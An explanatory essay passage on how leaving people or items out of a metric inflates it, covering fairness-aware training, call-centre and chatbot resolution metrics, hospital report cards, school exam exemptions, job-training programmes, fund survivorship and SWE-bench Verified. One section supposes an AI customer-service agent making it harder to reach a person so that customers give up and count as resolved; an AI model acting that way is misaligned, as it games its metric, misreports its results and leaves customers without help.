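Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a service that sorts cases into two classes. It started with two groups of 1,000 users each, and the model was about equally accurate for both. Random fluctuations then left one group slightly smaller, and retraining favoured the other. After 500 rounds, the smaller group had almost vanished from the data. Some members always remained because 1,000 newcomers joined the group every round. But a model fitted only to the larger group is right about half the time for the smaller one, so about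 half of the smaller group's members leave each round.

### Training for the worst-off users

Their remedy is distributionally robust optimization, or DRO. Instead of the average loss over the data as it stands, DRO minimises the highest average loss that anyone could produce by reweighting the data within a set limit:

worst-case loss of θ = maximum, over all distributions Q close enough to the data P, of the average of ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from Q

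The developers set the limit by choosing the smallest group they want to protect, say 10% of users. The limit must be loose enough to allow a reweighting that puts all the weight on that group. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as the average loss of any group of that size or larger, so reducing it lowers the upper bound on every such group's average loss. The developers don't need to know who belongs to which group or how many groups there are. This is useful for a speech recogniser because few services ask users about their accents.

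The worst-case loss also has an equivalent form that is easier to compute:

minimum over η of C × √(average of (ℓ − η)₊²) + η

The symbol (ℓ − η)₊ means the amount by which a loss exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't, and C is a constant that grows as the smallest protected group shrinks. Losses below η therefore count for nothing, and losses above it count as the square of the excess. The five losses in the example of self-paced learning were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 2.0 and 2.4. Self-paced learning with a cut-off of 1 keeps the first three. DRO with η at 1 counts those three as zero and the other two as 1 and 1.96, so it gives the most weight to the largest loss, which self-paced learning drops first.

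In the example with users at −1 and 1, DRO predicts 0 whatever the mix, as long as the smaller group stays above the protected size. Both groups keep 37% of their users, and any imbalance shrinks by 63% each round. But with a 90:10 mix, the average loss over current users is 1, compared with 0.36 under ordinary training, so a company that judges its models by that average would reject the DRO model.

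In the simulated service, DRO kept accuracy at about 80%, while ordinary training usually began to fail the smaller group after about 300 rounds. Even when that group made up 1% of the data, DRO still had 75% accuracy on it.

### The autocomplete study

To test the method on people, Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and some in standard American English. They made five mixes of the two dialects and trained two models on each, one with ordinary training and one with DRO. They then asked 1,000 online workers to retype ten tweets each with the help of one of the ten models. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

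With DRO, median satisfaction among workers typing African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0, and retention rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for those typing standard English. The workers' comments suggest they particularly liked having slang completed.

Real people gave the satisfaction ratings, but the researchers calculated the long-run dynamics. They estimated satisfaction and retention for mixes they had not tested, then put the estimates into the retention equation to see how the groups would grow or shrink. They say that a full online experiment would have been too expensive. They measured retention with a yes-or-no survey question, and the workers typed tweets assigned to them, which may not have been in their own dialect. The study is reasonable evidence that DRO can make a product better for a minority without making it much worse for the majority, but it doesn't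 show that anyone left, or that DRO would have kept them.

### When the neglected minority is bad data

DRO gives the most weight to the examples with the highest losses, and some of those examples are wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that false data inserted by an attacker, or ordinary labelling mistakes, can look just like a neglected minority. They leave open whether a method could protect unknown groups and also resist bad data.

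Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed in *DORO* that the problem is serious in practice. On a dataset used to predict whether people will reoffend, DRO did worse than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-served demographic group, and its accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 training examples with the highest losses, out of 5,049, DRO became stable and accurate. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO deteriorated badly again, while ordinary training hardly changed.

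To fix this, Zhai and colleagues discard a small share of the highest losses in each batch before applying DRO to the rest. In the example of five losses, discarding 20% removes the 2.4, so training concentrates on the 2.0. They report that this improved performance and stability on three datasets, and they say it answers the open question.

That is only partly right, because the method still relies on the loss alone, as self-paced learning does. If the 2.4 belongs to the only user from a rare group, the fix removes the person DRO was meant to protect.

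The developers also have to choose how much to discard without knowing how much of the data is bad. *Contextures* (2025), which presents the same experiments, acknowledges that some of the removed examples were not outliers.

### Fairness rules and competing services

A developer who does know which group each user belongs to could impose a fairness rule instead. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, found that several common rules don't stop a group from shrinking. They studied a system that accepts or rejects people from two groups by comparing a score with a threshold. It minimised the average error subject to one of four rules:

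- the same threshold for both groups;
- the same acceptance rate;
- the same rate of wrongly accepting unqualified people;
- the same average error.

When people leave because of errors, the first three rules can widen a small difference in retention between groups. As one group's share grows, the best thresholds move towards those that suit it, so it keeps more of its members and the other group keeps fewer. In simulations, one group sometimes came to dominate even when the other had more newcomers. Only equal error kept the groups' sizes in proportion to their numbers of newcomers, because it made members of both groups equally likely to leave.

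Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rule has to equalise whatever makes people leave. Loan applicants may leave because a lender rejects them, even correctly, and equalising error would not help then. A service could also equalise error by serving both groups equally badly.

Both of these studies assume a single service, whereas *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) considers several. Users divide their time among the services and move towards those that work better for them, while each service retrains on the users it has. Dean, Curmei and colleagues prove that the total loss, summed over all users and services, never rises. In the stable outcomes, apart from some fragile exceptions, each group uses only one service.

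With users at −1 and 1, two services can end up predicting −1 and 1, which cuts everyone's loss from 1 to zero. If there is only one service and one group leaves, its average loss can also fall close to zero, but the users who left have a loss of nearly 4. A service's own average isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because they differ in where the departing users went.

Competition doesn't help everyone, though. Services can settle into an arrangement far worse than the best one, and a small group can still do very badly. When Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups and kept adding services, the total loss fell but some groups' losses rose. The main result also covers only people who keep using one of the services. The model can include quitting as another option, but that does little to help someone who needs a service with only one provider.

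### Waiting times without the people who hung up

Telephone queues have a simpler version of the same problem, without machine learning. In the Erlang-A model, a standard mathematical model of call centres, a caller who hangs up never calls back, so each departure shortens the wait for everyone behind. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites a calculation for a busy call centre in which 3.1% of callers give up and the average wait falls from 8.8 seconds to 3.7, a real improvement for the callers who stay.

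But people who need help usually call again. The same paper cites an estimate that 85% of callers redial immediately when their emergency calls drop. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) applies this point to call centres for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, and finds that the Erlang-A queueing model makes staffing plans far too optimistic. Its own model counts callers who never get through as people denied benefits on procedural grounds.

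The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, uses the average speed of answer as its main telephone metric. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), about 25 million of the 93.5 million calls in the 2025 fiscal year ended without service, and the agency's wait-time metrics exclude all of them. Callers who accept the first offer of a callback are included, but with a wait of zero.

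| September 2025 | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Published speed of answer | 7 minutes |
| Callers who held until an employee answered | 19 minutes |
| Callers who abandoned the queue | 22 minutes |
| Callers waiting for a callback | 62 minutes |

Over the whole year, the published average wait was 15 minutes. Employees served 23.8 million callers by callback, after an average wait of 109 minutes, and 9.3 million who stayed on hold. With the callback waits included, callers waited roughly an hour and a half on average to speak to anyone. Waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than listening to hold music, which could justify reporting it separately but doesn't justify counting it as zero.

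None of this shows that the agency improved its figures by losing callers. Between October 2024 and September 2025, abandoned calls fell from 1.6 million a month to 911,000, while the number of callers served rose from 4.6 million to 5.1 million. Coverage and waiting times improved together, whereas losing callers would have reduced coverage. The auditors found that the service had improved and that the published figures were accurate, meaning that the agency had calculated them correctly by its own definitions. The Social Security Administration emphasised both findings in its press release *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025).

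It is harder to tell how much the service improved, because "served" includes callers who dealt only with an automated system. The number served rose by about 27 million in a year, while automated calls rose by about 31 million, so employees seem to have served fewer people than before. In the agency's satisfaction survey, 87% of respondents said their issue was resolved on first contact, but callers who reach only the automated system can't take the survey, so it can't show whether automation helped them. Employees handled about 35% of all calls, so the survey could not have reached the other 65%, including everyone who hung up in the queue.

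The agency also changed which metrics it published. Its website showed callback waits in spring 2025 but dropped them in July. Staff told the auditors that such choices reflected what the leadership thought mattered most to the public, and the agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year. The agency may also have wanted to look better, but the audit contains no evidence of that.

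### Counting silence as success

People who wait for a text chat often leave without closing the window. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues report in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (2025) that, as far as they know, all companies assume these customers received service, which inflates the companies' quality figures. Across 17 companies, 3% to 70% of conversations might have ended this way. These figures are upper limits because they include people who got an answer and didn't reply.

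For one American telecommunications company, the researchers separated the two groups with a model that reads the conversations. They estimated that 12.6% of all conversations were silent departures, which made up 71.3% of all abandonment. This implies that about 18% of customers gave up, though the company's records would have shown only about 5% of customers doing so. The error cost the company an estimated $5,457 per agent per year, because its human agents wasted time on customers who had already gone.

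The incentive is different when a company charges for each problem its AI agent resolves. Fin, an AI customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 per resolution. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer says the answer helped, and "assumed" if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. According to Fin's pricing page, assumed resolutions include frustrated customers who just leave. Sher describes another case in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. When a customer asks for a person, Fin can be set to collect some information first, and if the customer then stops replying, the conversation still counts as resolved.

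Suppose 100 customers use such an agent. It helps 50 of them, 30 ask for a person, and 20 give up without saying so. The resolution rate is 50% if the company counts those 20 as failures, 62.5% if it leaves them out, and 70% if it counts them as resolved. If the agent then makes it harder to reach a person, and ten more customers give up instead of asking, the last figure rises to 80% and the seller earns another $9.90, although the agent has helped nobody else.

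This incentive is plausible, but the practice is undocumented, and Intercom's rules limit it. Fin hands over customers it identifies as frustrated, and Intercom does not charge for those handovers. Intercom also cancels the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation, and it counts a customer who never answers a clarifying question as abandoned. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting*, businesses can also see the confirmed and assumed rates separately, so they don't have to rely on the combined figure.

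There is little independent evidence of how often assumed resolutions are wrong. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025), a business user, checked 40 conversations from four weeks. Fin's reports marked 16 as resolved, but bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved nine of those, which would cut the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5% (bosbeest's own figure of 12.5% seems to be a slip). This is one dissatisfied customer's count of a small sample, so it shows that the error happens but not how common it is.

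SparrowDesk (2026) also counts customers who leave without replying as assumed resolutions. Zendesk uses a stricter rule. If a customer doesn't follow up within 72 hours, a language model evaluates whether the agent resolved the request, and only conversations that pass count against the business's paid allowance. This removes the direct reward for silence and should catch plainly irrelevant or incomplete answers. But the model has only the transcript, and a customer who gives up after an answer that looks right but doesn't work leaves the same transcript as a satisfied customer.

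## Schools, hospitals and job programmes that choose whom to count

Hospitals, schools and training agencies often have to meet targets that a government defines and publishes, but they still have some control over which patients, pupils or applicants count. Their cases of membership manipulation are the best measured, because the people they leave out of the metric usually stay in other official records. A patient whom a surgeon turns away still appears in insurance claims, and a pupil whom a school exempts from an exam is still on its register.

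### Death rates for heart surgery

Bypass surgery routes blood around a blocked heart artery. In December 1990, New York State began publishing the death rate of bypass patients at each hospital, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. People call these publications report cards.

*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which New York's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The decline at first made the state's report cards look like a success. But *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) cites another study that found no significant difference between the declines from 1990 to 1992 in New York and in Massachusetts, which had no report cards.

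Surgeons also reported becoming more selective. In Schneider and Epstein's (1996) survey of heart specialists in Pennsylvania, *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*, 63% of surgeons said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients who needed a bypass. Cardiologists refer patients to surgeons, and 59% of them said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. Later accounts sometimes state the surgeons' result more strongly. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, say that 63% accepted only healthier candidates.

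In a New York survey cited by Leivaditis and colleagues, 66% of surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally high-risk patient with a torn aorta. Public report cards covered bypasses but not torn aortas. Because the risk was the same, the difference probably came from public reporting rather than ordinary medical caution. However, the survey measured what surgeons said they would do, not whom they treated.

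### What risk adjustment can correct

A raw death rate makes surgeons who take the sickest patients look worse than they are. Risk adjustment tries to correct this. New York records whether each bypass patient has any of about 40 conditions, such as diabetes, kidney failure or an earlier heart attack, and a statistical model uses them to estimate the patient's chance of dying in hospital. In the version that Cutler and colleagues use,

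risk-adjusted death rate = (observed death rate / predicted death rate) × statewide death rate

If 3% of a hospital's patients die, the model predicted 4%, and the statewide rate is 2.5%, the hospital's adjusted rate is 1.9%. With a perfect model, turning away sick patients would not improve the adjusted rate on average, because the predicted rate would fall along with the observed one.

But surgeons can examine their patients and learn things that aren't in the records the model uses. Dranove and colleagues point out that two patients may both have diabetes on file when one has a much more severe case. Suppose the model predicts a 4% risk of death for each of 100 diabetic patients, but 75 have mild diabetes and a 2% risk, while 25 have severe diabetes and a 10% risk. A surgeon who operates on all 100 can expect four deaths, as predicted. A surgeon who operates only on the mild cases can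 expect a death rate of 2% against a predicted 4%. That surgeon's adjusted rate would be half the state average without the surgeon being any better at surgery.

Dranove and colleagues give two reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even if the model were right on average. A poor surgeon's results may differ most from a good surgeon's on difficult cases, so a poor surgeon can look like a good one by taking easy cases. Results for very sick patients are also less predictable. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year expects only two or three deaths, so a little bad luck can put them at the bottom of the list. That may hurt their reputation more than equally good luck would help it.

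### Counting everyone who might need surgery

To measure the report cards' effects, Dranove and colleagues studied elderly heart-attack patients, a group that hospitals could not select. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals nearly always admit the patients who reach them, whereas most bypasses are planned and surgeons can turn patients down. Heart-attack patients only imperfectly represent the people who might have a bypass, since only about 16% of the elderly ones had one in 1994, and heart-attack patients made up only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients.

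The researchers used 1987 to 1994 claims data from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, and used patients' hospital costs in the previous year to measure how ill they already were. The table shows how these costs changed between 1990 and 1994.

| | New York and Pennsylvania | Three neighbouring states | All other states |
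|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack patients | +8.5% | +8.6% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | −1.6% | +0.1% |

By this measure, heart-attack patients became sicker at about the same rate everywhere, while bypass patients became clearly healthier only in the two states with report cards. Surgeons there were operating on more people, and the additional patients were healthier ones. In the main comparison, a heart-attack patient's chance of a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and the increase was entirely among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Angioplasty, in which doctors open the artery with a small balloon, became less common both for these patients and for those who had been in hospital, and treatment started later.

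The healthier heart-attack patients got no measurable benefit from the extra operations. Among patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis and did not rise significantly in the other.

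Dranove and colleagues then repeated the analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier studies had done. The one-year death rate in this group fell by about one percentage point, close to what one of the favourable studies had found. The researchers attribute this improvement to a composition effect. The report cards therefore appear to have saved lives when only bypass patients are counted, even though they appear to have done harm across everyone who had a heart attack.

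Some of the change in which hospitals treated which patients was probably good for patients. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals, which are often better equipped for difficult cases, were about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals were roughly a sixth healthier than before. Teaching hospitals also received sicker heart-attack patients. Report cards are meant to match patients to hospitals in this way, but over the period of the study the matching did not make up for the harm.

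The evidence that selection harmed patients is weaker than the evidence that selection occurred. In the main comparison, sicker patients had about as many bypasses as before, so a drop in bypasses cannot explain their worse health. Dranove and colleagues attribute it to delays, fewer angioplasties and other changes they could not observe. When they allowed for a separate long-term trend in New York and Pennsylvania, the differences in treatment largely disappeared, but the worse outcomes remained. The data also end no more than four years after the first report card, too early to show whether weak hospitals improved or gave up heart surgery.

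### What happened later

Cutler and colleagues followed New York's hospitals until 1999. A hospital lost about five of its roughly 50 bypass patients a month in the year after the state first named it as having high mortality. The patients it lost were the healthier ones, and its number of high-risk patients hardly changed. Its adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8%.

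A hospital that improved its figures by turning away sicker patients would show the opposite pattern. However, the researchers could sort patients only by their recorded conditions, so they would have missed selection based on what only the surgeon could see. A hospital that gets a bad rating partly through bad luck will also tend to do better afterwards, even if it changes nothing.

Another study of New York, which MDedge reported in 2006, found that the report cards did not change hospitals' market shares, but that surgeons with poor grades were more likely to retire or stop practising. Their departures also change the average, by removing surgeons instead of patients, and patients benefited from them if the grades were accurate.

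More recent reviews have not settled the dispute. In *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019) say that reviews have found mostly positive effects on patients, but that results vary too much between studies for a firm conclusion. Leivaditis and colleagues find modest improvements overall, and say the most consistently documented side effect is the avoidance of high-risk patients. Their narrative review does not formally assess bias, so it cannot show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding these patients.

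Patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly cannot pump enough blood, are an extreme case. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* (2019) cites evidence that heart-attack patients with cardiogenic shock were less likely to get angioplasty in states that published results. Some authorities then left these patients out of the published death rates, and Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors became less reluctant to treat high-risk patients. Excluding these patients removed a reason to refuse them treatment, although leaving the worst cases out of a metric usually makes it less informative.

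Transplant centres face a similar choice when they decide whether to accept an organ for a patient. If a centre's reputation depends on how long people survive after a transplant, patients who die on the waiting list do not count against it. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* (2022) describes a study of 9,628 Americans waiting for a heart. Centres accepted between 12.3% and 61.5% of the hearts offered to their highest-priority patients, after adjustment for differences between donors, patients and regions. Each 10% increase in acceptance went with a 27% lower death rate on the waiting list, and five-year survival after the transplant was no worse. The study doesn't establish that published survival rates caused some centres to accept fewer hearts.

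### Pupils whom schools reclassify

Schools can change whose scores count without turning anyone away. Florida introduced a new exam in the 1996–97 school year and used the results to identify low-performing schools. Scores from pupils in most disability categories did not count. Some of these categories, such as specific learning disabilities, leave far more room for judgement than others, such as blindness.

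Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, followed pupils in six large Florida counties from 1991 to 1999. They compared each pupil's classification before and after the exam began, so they would not mistake a change in the mix of pupils for a change in how schools treated them. They found that the exam raised a pupil's chance of being in an exempt category by 5.6 percentage points. The average was 8.9%, so NBER's *How School Administrators Cheat the Accountability Rules* (2003) described this as an increase of more than 50%.

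That figure is probably too high because it ignores the existing trend. The share of pupils in exempt categories had already risen from 7.3% to 8.8% in the four years before the exam, and by 1998–99 it had reached 10.8%, only two points higher. When Figlio and Getzler allowed for a steady trend, they estimated an effect of 1.0 percentage point for better-off pupils and 4.9 points for those poor enough to get free school lunches. The published rates imply that nearly 60% of pupils were in the poorer group, which makes the average effect about three points.

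The timing of the rise in disability classifications suggests that schools reacted to the exam. Fourth grade was the first year in which scores counted for the school. After the exam arrived, the share of poor pupils whom schools newly classified as disabled between third and fourth grade rose from 3.3% to 3.8%. The researchers found no significant change at any other step from first to fifth grade, whereas a general rise in diagnoses would have affected other grades too. The increase was only half a percentage point, so the evidence that schools reacted is stronger than the evidence for a large effect.

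Schools with many poor pupils, which had the most to fear from the exam, reclassified weak pupils more often than other schools. But *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (Cullen and Reback, 2006) reports that Hanushek and Raymond compared whole states and found no relationship between strong accountability policies and special-education rates after allowing for trends.

### Exemptions in Texas

From 1993, Texas rated each school Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary, based mainly on the share of its pupils who passed the state exams. From 1994, the rating also depended on the separate pass rates of white, Hispanic, Black and economically disadvantaged pupils, for each group with enough pupils at the school. Schools left out of these pass rates any pupils who were in special education, took the test in Spanish, had recently moved to the district or were absent. From 1996 to 1998, the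 average school left out about a quarter of its pupils.

Cullen and Reback reasoned that exemptions are most useful to a school just short of a threshold. If 68 of 100 pupils would pass and the threshold is 70%, exempting three who would fail raises the pass rate to 68 of 97, or 70.1%. If only 55 would pass, the school would have to exempt 22 to reach the threshold.

They first compared groups of pupils within the same school and year. If a group's expected pass rate was holding the school back, its exemption rate rose by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points more than that of other groups. The effect appeared for Hispanic and Black pupils but not for white pupils. They then looked at schools whose incentive to exempt pupils had grown since the previous year. Those aiming for the same rating in both years were 3.4 percentage points more likely to increase exemptions, but the average increase was only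 about 0.4 points.

Cullen and Reback call this "a moderate degree of strategic behavior". Its effect was too small to explain the state's improvement. Between 1994 and 1998, the average pass rate in mathematics rose from 41% to 73% for Black pupils and from 71% to 90% for white pupils. Removing one failing pupil in 100 raises a 60% pass rate by only 0.6 points, and the overall exemption rate fell after 1995.

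Their method may have missed some of the manipulation, because it infers each school's incentive from a model of what administrators expected. *Included To Be Excluded*, a more recent study by Choi, uses a rule change instead. In 1999, Texas began to count the scores of special-education pupils who took the exam, partly out of concern that schools were putting weak pupils into special education to protect their ratings. Schools could still exempt these pupils from the exam, and exemptions rose sharply that year.

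Schools with many special-education pupils had the most to lose from the new rule. Choi found that for every extra ten percentage points of a school's pupils in special education, exam participation among those pupils fell by 7 to 10 points. The pupils with the lowest earlier scores were the first to stop taking the exam. Average scores in special education rose, but when Choi followed the same pupils over time, their scores had not improved. The stayers' term was therefore roughly zero, and the gain came from the change in who took the exam.

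The same ten-point difference in a high school's share of special-education pupils was associated with a 0.7-point fall in their graduation rate and a 1.2-point fall in their employment rate in their late twenties. In 2001, Texas banned most of the exemptions but introduced an alternative test that did not count towards the rating, so schools could move their weakest pupils to that test.

### Pupils who never reach the tested grade

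Texas high schools gave the exam in tenth grade, so a school could keep a weak pupil out of the results by making them repeat ninth grade. If the pupil then dropped out, they never entered the results. Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008), in *Accountability Texas-style*, found that sharp increases in the number of pupils who repeated ninth grade or disappeared from school were associated with higher tenth-grade scores and better ratings.

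They also found that schools disproportionately excluded low achievers from the state exam in the elementary grades. Scores on that exam rose, but scores on the Stanford Achievement Test, which had no consequences for schools, did not rise to match. Exclusion could explain this gap, but so could lessons that prepared pupils narrowly for the state exam.

For another study of a Texas district, researchers in Austin and at Rice University interviewed teachers, administrators and pupils who had left. *School ratings rise as graduation rates fall* (2008), from the University of Texas at Austin, reports that more pupils dropped out or repeated a year while ratings improved.

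These are associations, and a school may have good reasons to make a pupil repeat a year. The timing is also disputed. Cullen and Reback cite work by Carnoy and colleagues, who found that the rise in Texas pupils repeating ninth grade began before the accountability system. Such a rise would make tenth-grade scores look better whatever its cause.

### Why a strong pupil may move to a weak group

Separate targets for subgroups are supposed to stop schools from neglecting a minority whose results barely affect the average. The federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 set such targets nationally and required schools to test at least 95% of pupils. Pupils with disabilities became a subgroup with the same target as everyone else, although a subgroup could also satisfy the law if its share of pupils below the standard fell by 10% in a year.

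This removed the main benefit of classifying a weak pupil as disabled, but Figlio and Getzler predicted that it would create a reason to classify strong ones. Suppose that 12 of a school's 40 disabled pupils meet the standard, or 30%, and the target is 35%. If the school classifies four good pupils with mild dyslexia as disabled, 16 of 44 meet the standard, or 36%. The subgroup now passes, while the rate for the whole school stays the same. If the school also published a rate for pupils without disabilities, it could raise both rates by moving pupils who fell between the two averages, as in the Will Rogers phenomenon.

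Figlio and Getzler had no data on whether schools did this. The earlier Texas rules did not count special-education scores, which created the opposite incentive, and there is some evidence that schools responded to it. In *When Does Accountability Work?*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) found that schools with a chance of a Recognized rating put more low scorers and slightly fewer high scorers into special education.

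### When pressure improved learning

Deming and colleagues also provide the best evidence that accountability helped pupils. They compared successive year groups at the same Texas high schools and followed the pupils to age 25. The pass rate a school needed to avoid a Low-Performing rating rose by five points a year, from 25% in 1995 to 50% in 2000, so a school could be safe one year and at risk the next. The table shows how being at a school at risk affected pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam, compared with similar pupils in years when the same school was safe.

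| | School at risk of Low-Performing | School with a chance of Recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics exam | +4.7 points | −0.4 points |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Yearly earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

The gains in the first column are good evidence of real learning, because college degrees and wages are much harder for a school to manipulate than its own exam results, and the study also tracked pupils whose scores did not count. Schools at risk of a low rating seem to have taught more mathematics and added staff, especially in remedial classes.

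Schools with a chance of a Recognized rating raised the rate at which they newly classified low-scoring pupils as needing special education, from about 2% to more than 4%. These pupils no longer had to meet the normal graduation requirements and took less mathematics.

Deming and colleagues attribute the difference to how many pupils each kind of school would have had to reclassify. The average school at risk of a low rating had 212 pupils in a year group, and only 56% had passed the eighth-grade mathematics exam, which leaves about 93 who had failed. It could hardly reclassify enough of them to change its rating. The average school near the Recognized threshold had 114 pupils and a pass rate of 84%, so only about 18 had failed, and moving a few of them could change the rating. Schools had the most incentive to change who was counted when few of their pupils were struggling, and doing so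 harmed those pupils.

### Applicants who are easy to place

Training agencies choose their participants before the programme starts. The Job Training Partnership Act created a federal programme for disadvantaged people in the United States that began in the 1980s. Its more than 600 training centres had to meet performance standards based on participants' jobs and wages soon after training. Centres could not train everyone who was eligible, and the standards gave them a reason to choose people who would find work easily, which is called cream skimming.

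The standards measured how participants did, not how much the training helped them. Suppose training would raise one applicant's chance of finding a job from 75% to 80%, and another's from 25% to 45%. The centre's figures look better if it takes the first applicant, but training would help the second four times as much.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that performance systems had mostly failed to increase the benefit of training but had encouraged cream skimming. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that the resulting gains or losses in efficiency were small.

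Both conclusions can be true. In a later account, Heckman and colleagues used an experiment at 16 of the training centres to estimate how much training raised people's earnings. Participants' early success in the labour market did not predict their long-run gains, and in some cases those who did best early on gained less. If easily placed applicants benefit about as much as others, choosing them hardly changes the programme's total benefit, and Heckman and colleagues found signs of a small increase. Even if the total does not fall, an applicant who loses a place to someone easier to employ is worse off, and such applicants are likely to have the poorest prospects.

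Centres also influenced when people were counted. Heckman and colleagues cite evidence from Courty and Marschke that agencies timed enrolments, job placements and departures in ways consistent with maximising their scores. A centre could, for example, delay the official departure of someone still unemployed in the hope that they would find work first. Congress replaced the programme in 1998, and there seem to be no comparable measurements of cream skimming since 2020, so it is unclear how common the practice is in job programmes today.

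## Benchmarks and leaderboards that leave out failures

Many commercial databases list only the funds that are still open, so an investment company can remove a fund's whole record from them by closing the fund.

*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) measured how much leaving out defunct funds inflates average returns. It covered 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995, including 725 that had disappeared by the end, mostly through mergers or liquidation. Those 725 had earned about four percentage points a year less than the survivors. Leaving them out raised the average annual return by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, 0.37 points in five-year samples and about one point in samples longer than 15 years.

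The average becomes more inflated over longer periods because companies tend to close a fund after several bad years rather than one. The database therefore still includes most of the funds that did badly last year but is missing many that did badly ten years ago. An investor who expects 9% a year but earns 8% will overestimate the final sum after 20 years by about a fifth.

Even after the dead funds are put back, their recorded averages can understate their managers' skill, because a fund may close after a run of bad luck, before it has a chance to recover. CFA Institute (2013) summarises research that estimates this reverse survivorship bias at 0.46% to 0.62% a year.

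When researchers compute AI benchmark scores, they drop tasks that turn out to be faulty, runs that crashed and unreleased models. They often have good reasons, but dropping these can change the score by much more than one point.

### Cleaning a benchmark

SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, normally scores each fix with hidden tests taken from the original project. Some of those tests check for details that aren't in the bug report. One requires the exact wording of a warning, which the developers chose in a discussion the agent can't see.

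OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark. Three people reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one was enough to remove it. The review removed 68.3% of the tasks, or about 1,160, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest as a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

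The model was the same, so the whole rise is a composition effect. The two scores also give a rough idea of how GPT-4o did on the rejected tasks. If the 500 tasks are typical of those that survived the review, and r is the pass rate on the rejected ones, then

16% = 0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × r

which makes r about 8%. GPT-4o therefore passed roughly one in twelve of the rejected tasks, so they can't all have been impossible. OpenAI acknowledges that the review was probably overzealous.

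Fewer than 10% of the tasks in the new set would take a developer more than an hour, compared with about 22% in the original, so pass rates could have risen simply because the reviewers kept easier tasks. To check, OpenAI compared pass rates within bands of similar difficulty. A shift towards easy tasks alone would have left the rate in each band unchanged, but the rates rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands. This is good evidence that the review removed unfair tasks. Reviewers could also have removed some tasks within a band that were hard but fair, since a vague bug report can make a task harder as well as unfair.

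Removing invalid tasks makes a benchmark a better measure of skill, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The best agents scored 20% on the original benchmark in August 2024. Plotting that score alongside GPT-4o's 33.2% on the reduced benchmark would suggest rapid progress, even though GPT-4o had scored lower than those agents on the original tasks. If the results for each task still exist, researchers can recalculate the old agents' scores using only the remaining tasks.

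A laboratory may also leave out tasks that it can't run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives scores on the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch AI validated on its own equipment. A model that solves 387 of them scores 80%. Its score on all 500 would be between 77.4% and 80.6%, depending on how many of the missing 16 it solved. The omission hardly matters when every model gets the same 484 tasks, but it could decide a close comparison with a score that another laboratory measured on the full set.

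### Tasks that a model keeps failing

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common flaw was tests that required details the task description didn't specify. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions from memory. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

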